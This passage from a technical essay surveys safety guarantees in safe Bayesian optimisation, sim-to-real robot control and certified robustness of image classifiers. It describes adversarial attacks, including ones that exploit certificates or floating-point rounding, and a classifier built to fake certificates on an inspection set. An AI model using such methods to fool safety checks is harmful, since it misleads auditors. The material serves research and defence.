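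In theory, the possible safety violation grows gradually with the error in the norm bound B. If B is too low by ΔB, then with the promised probability no trial falls below the threshold by more than ΔB·σ, where σ is the standard deviation at the setting from which SafeOpt extended the safe set. But a user who does not know whether ΔB is 1 or 100 cannot tell how large the violation could be. Choosing a "very conservative" bound does not solve this, because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, it is unclear what that would mean for a quantity nobody can estimate.

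The kernel can be wrong too. Fiedler and colleagues found unsafe trials when they overestimated its length scale by a factor of four. According to the review, Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations caused by wrongly chosen kernel constants in a hardware application.

### LoSBO and the slope an engineer can judge

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect with what they already know about the application. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) uses the slope limit L, which SafeOpt needed anyway, and a limit E on the measurement error. After a reading y, a setting at distance d joins the safe set if

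y − E − L·d ≥ h.

If the noise bound E and the Lipschitz bound L are both correct, the true value at a measured setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d at a setting a distance d away. The new setting is therefore certain to be safe, not just probably safe, when y − E − L·d ≥ h. With h = 0, y = 0.8, E = 0.1 and L = 2, this covers every setting within 0.35 of the measured one. LoSBO still uses the confidence band to choose among safe settings, so a poor β can waste trials without making them unsafe.

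LoSBO did best in the table, but Fiedler and colleagues had calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. The test therefore shows how LoSBO performs with a good L, which a user may not have. If the true limit in the example is 3, a setting 0.35 away could have a value of 0.7 − 1.05 = −0.35. When L is too low, the shortfall is at most (L_true/L − 1) times the measured surplus y − E − h, plus any measurement error beyond E. An engineer can therefore calculate beforehand how far below the safety threshold a 50% error in L could put the system.

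Researchers disagree about whether engineers can judge L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to decide case by case. The review calls the task "not trivial". Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, argue that users usually know neither L nor a bound on the noise. Estimating L from trials on the real machine does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

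The difficulty is greatest near the edge of stability. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues give the example x(k+1) = ax(k). After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and grown to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. A slope limit that covered both cases would be so large that LoSBO could hardly explore. But if f is continuous, the limit only has to hold where f is at least h, because f cannot become unsafe without first passing through h. The limit therefore doesn't have to cover a steep drop that lies entirely below h, but it must cover one that begins above h. Fisac and colleagues used the same kind of argument for disturbance bounds.

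I still think the case for L is stronger, because an engineer can dispute a claim such as "raising this gain by 1% adds at most 2 millimetres to the tracking error", but not an RKHS norm of 10. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some pathological cases, although they did not encounter one.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) avoids assumptions about f by offering a weaker guarantee. Its method uses feedback from past trials to keep the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen level, which must be above zero. At 10%, two of 20 trials may be unsafe. That is acceptable if an unsafe trial wastes an experiment, but hardly if it injures a patient. With noisy feedback, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and requires a bound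 on how often large measurement errors occur.

### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO keeps SafeOpt's band but estimates the norm during the search. A neural network first predicts the norm from the readings. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the readings, calculates their norms, and checks whether the prediction exceeds their average by a statistical margin. If the check keeps failing, the algorithm multiplies the prediction by a safety factor chosen by the user. In an example with a true norm of 1, the prediction had to exceed 5.71 with 5 readings and 1.71 with 50.

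This gives a guarantee only if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the real function. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that some functions violate this condition, especially when there are few readings and the random functions vary too little.

The 2025 method of Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues replaces the average with a ranking. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards those with the largest norms (just under 80 at the paper's settings) and uses the largest remaining norm, unless the neural network's prediction is higher. If the norm of f comes from the same distribution as the random ones, then, with 99% confidence, the estimate has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. Once the band's own 1% risk is included, the guaranteed probability of safety is 89%, a weak guarantee for a task in which no trial may fail.

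The method did better than that in tests, underestimating the norm for only 2 of 200 functions and tuning a real pendulum in 30 trials without a failure. But the 200 functions came from much the same kind of random generator as the one the algorithm uses, so they nearly satisfied the assumption by construction.

Estimation therefore replaces the assumption that the norm is at most B with the assumption that the machine's response resembles a typical output of the generator. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption "implies a sampling oracle" and that the method is essentially Bayesian. The generator's constants, such as the number of terms and the range of their coefficients, are no easier to relate to a motor or a patient than B was.

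This change has a practical benefit, because measurements can correct a bad initial assumption. In one PACSBO experiment, SafeOpt and PACSBO both started with assumptions suited to a norm of about 0.4, when the true norm was 2. SafeOpt ran unsafe trials and PACSBO did not. However, PACSBO's guarantee provided no assurance in that case, and its safety depended on the neural network's prediction.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) offers a method with a firmer basis. It takes readings of f on a grid and calculates the norm of the smoothest function that passes through them. This norm is never above the true one, and it rises as the grid gets finer. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of the grid spacing, so one can estimate the true norm by fitting a curve to the calculated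 norms and extending it to a spacing of zero. For a sine wave with a true norm of 21.192, this gave an estimate of 21.190, and a variant designed to err on the high side gave 21.288.

The theorem describes what happens as the spacing between points approaches zero, and Wenzel and colleagues call the use of finitely many points "to some extent heuristic". They used up to 513 noise-free readings for functions of one variable. They also assume that every reading is safe to take, which suits their application, where f is a control law that a computer can evaluate anywhere. Someone who could measure a real machine at any setting would already know which settings were safe. An engineer could instead apply the method to a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but would then have the norm of the simulated machine rather than the real one.

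## Controllers trained in simulation and used on real robots

Engineers now train many robot controllers in simulators, where crashes do no damage. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The resulting controller suits the simulator, which differs from the real robot in many small ways. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap or the sim-to-real gap.

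Domain randomisation is a common way to handle differences between simulation and reality. Before each simulated run, a program draws new random values for quantities such as friction, mass, delay, lighting and colour. A controller that works in all these simulations should also work on the real robot, provided that reality resembles one of them. The ranges of the random values therefore act as a disturbance model.

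Without randomisation, a network trained in simulation can perform much worse on real data. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to estimate a cube's orientation from simulated camera images. Its error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, about what random guessing would give. When the training images were randomised, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

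### The robot hand

An OpenAI project taught a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves. A neural network used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the faces and flip the cube without dropping it.

In earlier work, engineers set the ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomisation starts from a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand, and widens each range as training proceeds. It repeatedly picks one quantity, fixes it at the top or bottom of its range, draws the others at random and records how well the controller does. If average performance over enough runs exceeds a threshold, it moves that end of the range outwards by a fixed step, and if the average falls below a lower threshold, it moves the end back. In the final ranges, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams and its width from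 49 to 66 millimetres.

Nobody expects gravity to vary that much. The idea was that a network too small to memorise a solution for every simulator would have to learn to adapt to whichever one it was in. There is good evidence that the network used its memory to do this. In simulation, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over a run, to around 4 seconds. Akkaya and colleagues could predict from the contents of the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. When they changed the simulated physics mid-run, the hand slowed and failed more often, then recovered.

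Wider ranges also helped on the real hand. The table shows results for a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50. Each figure for the real hand is the mean of ten trials.

| Ranges used in training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
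| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest, with much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first and fourth controllers scored almost the same in simulation, but the fourth did five times as well on the real robot hand. The simulated test used the same manually set ranges that the first controller had trained on, so it overstated how well that controller would work on the real hand.

The Rubik's cube test was to apply a fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving it. The scramble required 26 face turns and 17 flips. Using sensors inside the cube, the best controller completed at least half the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. Two full completions in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

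Akkaya and colleagues also tested the hand under disturbances absent from training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but the researchers did not measure how often it failed.

### Why wide ranges are not a certificate

The automatic procedure widens a range whenever the controller performs well enough in simulation. The final ranges therefore describe what the controller can handle in the simulator, and the procedure does not check whether the real hand's properties fall within them.

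Training doesn't guarantee safety even inside the ranges, because it improves average performance and can leave failures in rare combinations. If 20 quantities vary independently, about one in a million randomly drawn simulations has all 20 in the upper half of their ranges. The procedure tests the ends of the ranges, but only one quantity at a time.

The ranges also cover only the quantities somebody thought to list. Akkaya and colleagues tried to allow for other physical effects by using randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulated hand. This probably made the controller more robust, but it is hard to say which real effects these disturbances resemble.

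Good results on real hardware can also go out of date. An earlier controller for the block task initially averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. It averaged 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, presumably because they had since modified the equipment.

Domain randomisation has since become routine in training, and researchers are now looking for methods to add to it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a real four-legged robot plays a game against a person in which the attacker must reach a line before time runs out. All five controllers tested had trained with the same randomisation. When attacking, two of them stayed safe in only 30% to 60% of trials, and a third violated safety in every trial. A controller trained together with a safety filter was more robust. Varying the physics had not prepared the others for human tactics missing from their training. A survey, *The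 Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), still describes the gap between simulation and reality as a "very complex yet very important problem".

### An adversary at every state

Designing for the worst simulator in a set, rather than the average one, could give a guarantee. The standard formulation starts from a Markov decision process, which lists a system's states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published versions in which these probabilities are uncertain. In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary chooses them from a set P(s,a) that belongs to state s and action a. The best guaranteed value of a state is then

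V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is a possible next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards.

The adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. This property, called rectangularity, makes the problem tractable. Each minimum is a small, separate problem, so a computer can start with a guess for V and update one state at a time until the values settle, much as it would without an adversary. If the choices were linked, the most harmful choice in one state might rule out the most harmful choice in another. The computer would then have to consider all states together, which is intractable in general.

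Rectangularity misrepresents a disturbance with a single hidden cause, such as friction. Suppose a robot hand must grip a cube and then let it slide into a new position. With high friction, the grip succeeds 99% of the time and the slide 80%. With low friction, the figures are reversed. At either friction level, both steps succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.80, or 79%. But rectangularity lets the adversary choose low friction for the grip and high friction for the slide, which lowers the probability to 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. Over ten such pairs of steps, the true probability of success is 9.7%, while the guaranteed probability is 1.2%.

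Rectangularity also means that the best controller needs no memory, because the adversary chooses afresh in each state and a slip in one state gives no information about friction in the next. OpenAI's robot hand did benefit from memory, because properties such as the cube's size stayed the same throughout a run.

The extra caution is useful when a floor is slippery in some places and not in others. A rectangular set covers that variation, unlike a simulator that draws one friction value per run. In both cases, the designer still has to decide how large the set should be.

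### Fifty-nine runs

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure the gap between a real robot and a simple model. In each trial, they bring the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and measure the distance between its state a moment later and the state the model predicted. They repeat this many times and keep the largest distance.

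The probability that 59 independent trials all miss the 5% of possible trials with the largest gaps is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Fifty-nine trials therefore give 95% confidence that at most 5% of further trials will exceed the largest gap so far. In general, N trials give a confidence of 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ that at most a share ε will exceed it. At 95% confidence, reducing the share to 1% takes 299 trials, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

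The rule requires independent trials from a fixed distribution, and its guarantee covers only further trials from that distribution. It doesn't require a kernel, a norm or a Gaussian distribution.

Akella and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality for small robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and for a quadruped. They ran 600 trials on the first and 100 on the second, enough to bound the gap in 99.5% and 97% of further trials, respectively, with 95% confidence. They then added a random disturbance, no larger than the measured gap, to every step of the model and looked for controllers that would succeed in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. Without further tuning, these controllers succeeded in all 40 test runs in the Robotarium and all ten on the quadruped. At the same confidence level, these results show only that the failure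 rate is below about 7% in the Robotarium and 26% on the quadruped.

The successful runs matter because the theory does not fully connect the measured gap to safety on the robot. The bound applies to one step at a time, but a run may last 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps exceed the bound, independently, only 37% of runs stay within it throughout, though exceeding it need not cause a crash. The simulated disturbances are also independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel out, like the bell-curve noise in the lane. If a real robot always veered slightly to the left, its errors would add up. The trials also used random commands, whereas a controller may keep choosing commands whose effects the model predicts least accurately.

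### Subtracting the gap

Comparing whole runs avoids the problem of adding up single steps. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), the same three engineers gave each run of a quadruped a score, which is positive if its walking speed stays within set limits. They estimated the lowest score in simulation and the largest difference between simulated and real scores, and subtracted the second from the first. In their laboratory, this gave

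0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091.

The result is negative, so there was no certificate, and the real robot broke the limits. Its worst laboratory run, at full speed, scored −0.045. The researchers thought this was probably because the battery lost voltage as it discharged, a disturbance that would grow during testing.

The sampling rule also works with this subtraction. Suppose an engineer runs one controller in 59 random scenarios, both in simulation and on the robot, and the real score is never more than 0.105 below the simulated one. If the simulated score is above 0.105 in every scenario, then with 95% confidence the robot will fail in at most 5% of further runs. This guarantee covers complete runs, but the engineer has to measure the gap again after changing the controller.

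The walking study searched for the worst case with a method similar to SafeOpt's instead of using the 59-run rule. Its proof needs a bound on the same kind of norm that SafeOpt's users cannot know. Trying six different bounds changed the estimated minimum score in simulation by at most 0.009, but this does not show that any of the bounds was correct.

A new floor changes the distribution, so the 59 runs no longer support the guarantee. The walking study measured a gap of 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4°, and the gaps on grass and sand fell between these values. A controller with a simulated score of 0.12 would be certified in the laboratory, with a margin of 0.015, but not on the ramp, where the margin is −0.007. More laboratory runs would not reveal this, because they would only make the engineer more confident about the laboratory. Outdoors, the real robot slipped,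 and two of its failures were catastrophic.

An engineer could include several types of floor in the sample, but the guarantee would then apply to that mixture. If ramps made up 4% of runs, the robot could fall on every ramp and still meet the 5% limit. There would also be a 9% chance that none of the 59 runs was on a ramp.

A measured gap can also be wrong because it leaves out randomness. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller they had designed earlier for a bounded gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. The bound varied with the robot's state and command but did not allow for randomness in the simulator's response. When the simulator included random effects, a small wheeled robot with this controller collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs. A new controller, based on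 a gap that accounts for randomness, had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

The new theorem guarantees less than that result suggests. It guarantees only that the average path is safe, with a probability of about 96%, and an average path can miss an obstacle that some individual runs hit. The proof also requires an upper limit on the variance, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimated from data and then increased roughly tenfold. They used the detailed simulator in place of a real robot, so the remaining gap between that simulator and a real robot is unmeasured.

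### Filters that trained against an adversary

These measurements used models with only a few state variables. A detailed model of a quadruped has 36, far too many to solve the safety game on a grid as Fisac and colleagues did. Adversarial reinforcement learning approximates the solution by training two neural networks against each other, one to keep the robot safe and the other to find disturbances that make it fail.

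Oh and colleagues trained their filter this way, with an adversary that could push a simulated quadruped anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons of force. Their theorem applies to the exact solution of the game, and they acknowledge that it does not directly carry over to a neural approximation. The filter that intervenes at the last moment was safe in only 38% of runs, whereas an exact solution would have kept it safe in all of them.

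Results on real quadrupeds are encouraging, though they come from a few demonstrations. In *MAGICS* (2024), a robot with an adversarially trained filter stayed upright for a 25-second test while people tugged at it with a force that peaked above 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), the simulated adversary could push with up to 30 newtons, partly to account for differences between the simulator and reality. The real robot then jumped across a gap and landed safely. Pushes on the torso can represent many modelling errors, but they don't reproduce a faulty sensor or a delayed command.

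So and colleagues tested their filter, which guards against a total budget of disturbance, on a disturbance that broke a modelling assumption. A real quadruped had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. The drone kept a constant speed and heading in training, but turned towards the robot at random in the test. Their filter had the best safety rate of those compared. With the second-best filter, which is based on the same kind of game as Fisac and colleagues' filter, the robot collided with the drone when the drone turned into its path. This favours the budget approach for sudden changes of course, although neither filter's certificate covers a drone that can turn without limit.

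### Neural certificates under changed dynamics

For small neural networks, a computer can check a certificate at every state instead of relying on trials. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train a network to give each state a value V, which works like a barrier function except that low values are safe. V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1.2 in unsafe states, and it must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. The system then can't enter an unsafe state, because V would have to rise.

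Now suppose that a disturbance can shift the next state by up to δ. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the shift can raise V by at most Lδ. V still falls as long as

δ < ε/L.

Training therefore favors a V with a gentle slope. The formula is conservative because it uses the steepest slope of V anywhere. For an inverted pendulum, with the slope limit that worked best, the formula allows a δ of only about 0.001. A verification program that checked the condition directly could certify a δ of 0.0084.

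The next table compares four ways of training on the pendulum. The "success" columns give the percentage of runs that reach the goal safely when an adversary shifts the next state at every step by up to the stated amount.

| Training method | Certified δ | Success at 0.005 | Success at 0.008 | Success at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 72% | 41% | 39% |
| Limit on the slope of V | 0.0084 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
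| Extra margin at each sampled state | 0.0033 | 78% | 68% | 69% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.0078 | 100% | 100% | 89% |

Every run within the certified bounds succeeded, as the proof requires. For the controller with a slope limit, a disturbance only 19% above the bound caused 30% of runs to fail. Random disturbances were much less harmful. All four controllers succeeded in every run with random shifts as large as 0.05, more than 30 times what the standard certificate allows.

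The certified bound is a poor guide to the δ at which failures begin. In a second task, docking one vehicle with another, the controller with a slope limit had a certified δ of 0.0172 but succeeded in every run at 0.03 and in 83% of runs at 0.05. The controller trained on adversarial examples had a certified δ of 0.0131 but succeeded in only 17% of runs at 0.05, half the standard controller's rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this low rate to the training examples, which went no higher than 0.01.

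All these tests were run in simulation, and the disturbance was always an error in the next state. Wang and colleagues leave sensor errors and deviations in the controller's output to future work. Their proof covers a change in friction only if the change never shifts the next state by more than δ, and establishing that would require measurements on the real robot.

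## Image classifiers certified against small changes

Wang, Wu and Singh's pendulum certificate covered every shift of the state up to a distance δ. Image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "swan", have certificates of much the same form. The disturbance is a change to the picture, and the failure is a change of label. Classifiers are a simpler case than the pendulum because they handle each picture once, so errors can't build up from step to step.

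### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have since proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. Certificates are meant to end this cycle by proving that no attack of a given kind can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

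The kind of attack must be specified in advance, in what security researchers call a threat model. A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. In the usual threat model, an attacker can add any change whose length is less than r, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers. The disturbance set is therefore a ball of radius r around the original picture. A change of length 1 could turn one number from 0 to 1, or alter a hundred numbers by about 25 grey levels each on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

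One way to certify such a ball is to use a Lipschitz constant L, as LoSBO did for machine settings. If the top label's lead over every other label can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, a lead of more than L·r guarantees that the label stays the same throughout the ball. For large networks, known bounds on L tend to be so high that the certified radius is tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed a network for which a tight bound is easy to compute, and trained versions with one to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

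### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The classifier labels many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added, and the most common label wins. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every number in the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label stays the same for every change shorter than

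R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Take σ = 0.5 and suppose that 99% of noisy copies get the label "swan". The runner-up then has at most 1%, and

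R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

Suppose an attacker moves the picture in some direction. Among all classifiers that label 99% of its noisy copies "swan", the one that loses the label after the smallest move has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. The noise along any direction has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the original picture. Once the picture has moved by 1.16, it sits on the boundary, and only half of its noisy copies are still labeled "swan". Every other such classifier keeps the label for at least that distance.

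A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise of 0.5 on each has a total length of about 194, far more than 1.16. Only one direction matters to the worst-case classifier. Almost none of the noise lies in that direction, but an attacker puts the whole change into it.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. They use a lower bound that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. Even if all the copies agree, the bound is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the underlying classifier has no memory. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out that a classifier that switched its answer after a million calls could obtain a false certificate.

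Apart from that, the proof requires no information about the network, such as a norm (as in SafeOpt) or a slope. The method therefore works on classifiers of any design. It is still used, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) bases some of its theory on the same Gaussian formula.

Accuracy falls because the network has to recognise very noisy pictures. The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that get the right label and a radius of at least the stated size. The last column converts each radius into a uniform change of brightness on a 224 by 224 picture.

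| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Equivalent change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 grey levels |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 grey levels |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 grey levels |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 grey levels |

### Changes outside the ball

Raising every number in such a picture by 1% of the full scale is a change of length 3.9, more than three times the radius in the swan example. The largest uniform change the certificate covers is 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level, so even a slight exposure adjustment takes the picture outside the certified ball.

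A disturbance outside the certified ball may still leave the label unchanged. For example, camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has a length of about 1.5, which puts it outside the ball, but it should hardly affect a classifier that already averages over noise more than a hundred times as strong.

The certified set is a ball for mathematical reasons and was not derived from a study of what attackers do. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same label probabilities would switch to another label. A ball is therefore exactly the set that Gaussian noise can certify when nothing else is known about the network. An attacker has little reason to care about the sum of squared changes. Rotating a picture slightly, for example, can produce a very long change that looks harmless. Adding a small number to a word makes no sense, so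 researchers have had to define other sets for text, such as a limited number of edits.

### Strong certificates for wrong labels

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for pictures outside the ball that still appeared natural. They allowed large changes as long as these were smooth and kept the colours roughly in balance. The smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered pictures and certified the wrong labels. It labelled one picture of a black swan "hook". Another altered picture had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

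The table compares the mean radii of original and altered pictures. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes.

| Pictures | Noise σ | Mean radius, original | Mean radius, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
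| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had the larger radii at every noise level, but on ImageNet they did clearly worse at the two higher noise levels. This may be partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, to save computing time. They describe their results as if the altered pictures had the larger radii throughout.

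Networks certified by interval bounds have the same problem as smoothed ones. Interval bounds track how far the values in each layer can move if every number in the picture changes by up to 8 grey levels. Ghiasi and colleagues also tested nine small networks certified this way. On average, 33% of altered pictures got a wrong label with a certificate, compared with 28% of unaltered pictures that got the right label with one.

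Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees only that the label is constant near the picture the classifier receives. The label may still be wrong, and the picture may not be the one the photographer took. If the picture has been altered, the certified ball is centred on the altered version, and the original lies outside it.

The certificates force the attacker to make a larger change. If the original is certified as "swan" within a radius of 0.47 and the altered picture as "hook" within a radius of 0.65, the two balls can't overlap, because a picture in both would have two labels. The pictures must therefore be at least 1.12 apart. A uniform brightness change of about 5 grey levels moves a CIFAR-10 picture about that far, and few people would notice it.

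### What a defender learns from a certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certified radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Papers usually describe it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But if the input has already been attacked, the nearest picture with a different label may be the clean one, so having a certificate is no evidence that an input is clean.

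An extreme example is a classifier that ignores the picture and always gives the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it would get a radius of 0.34 for every input, including a blank page. Given the results on CIFAR-10, a large radius is also not a reliable sign that a picture is untouched. Attackers can even aim for a large radius. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius certified for the wrong label.

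Certificates may also help attackers, who needn't search inside a certified ball. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that uses certificates this way. It found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They advise keeping certificates confidential. That seems sensible when outsiders can only send pictures to the classifier, but someone with a copy of the model can compute the certificates themselves.

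Certificates still exclude one class of attack for good, which no uncertified defence has managed. The attack that exploits certificates finds smaller changes, but every one must still be longer than the original picture's certified radius, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. A defender can also use the certificate of a picture that may have been attacked. If its radius is 1.16 and the attacker could not have made a change longer than 1, the original lies within that radius, so it had the same label and the attack did not change it.

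The difficulty is the second assumption, that the change is small. Somebody who uploads a picture to a website can darken it by 5% as easily as by 0.1%, and nothing in the threat model prevents this. The certificate is valuable where something outside the classifier limits the length of the change, but it is hard to think of many such cases. Even a limit of one grey level on each colour value would not be enough in the swan example, because it allows changes of length 1.5 on a 224 by 224 picture.

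Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security. Their main worry is that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. That is plausible, but it concerns how people present certificates, not whether the theorem is useful.

### The assumption of exact arithmetic

Attacks can also succeed inside the certified ball, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven decimal digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. In the terms of the lane example, rounding is a disturbance that enters by another route, since it acts inside the computer while the picture stays within its bound.

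Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found such failures in models that nobody had tampered with, using real test pictures. For 9,671 test images of handwritten digits, they found an altered version that an ordinary digit-reading network labelled differently. They then ran a verification program to check whether the label stayed constant out to the altered version's distance from the original. The program wrongly confirmed that it did for 1,531 of the images, or 16%.

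These violations do no extra harm in practice, because the attacks succeed right at the edge of the certified region, where a label might change at a distance of 0.9999999 instead of 1. In one example, the rounding error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues also calculated the length of each change with ordinary rounded arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the attacks' highest success rate on a set of simple linear classifiers dropped from 23% to 0.16%.

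However, subtracting a small allowance from every radius does not always fix the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier, with extremely large inputs and extremely small weights, for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain the true value. When they used it, none of their attacks on randomly generated linear classifiers succeeded.

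Rounding can undermine smoothing in a more basic way. The proof relies on two neighbouring pictures producing many of the same noisy copies, so that the labels of one picture's copies are evidence about the labels of the other's. Voráček and Hein showed that this overlap can almost vanish on a computer, because adding noise to a stored number can produce only certain results, which depend on the original number. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, they could find a second one within two grey levels of it such that a noisy copy of the first had at most a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the second.

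Voráček and Hein then built a classifier that responds to these traces. In a one-dimensional example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although the label changed at a distance of 0.82. They also describe a classifier with certified radii of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each of which has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an inspection on a known set of test pictures. They compare this to carmakers programming diesel engines to recognise emissions tests.

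With the repair, the program uses random whole numbers to draw each noisy number directly from a list of permitted values, instead of adding rounded noise to the picture. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 9.87 seconds, up from 9.82. Certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 models tested, which suggests that rounding had not distorted the published results for such models.

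### Networks that behave differently once deployed

A certificate can fail in this way even if the program that issues it makes no rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but the network runs on rounded numbers. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and found none at the radii people would use in practice, which were between 0.14 and 0.3.

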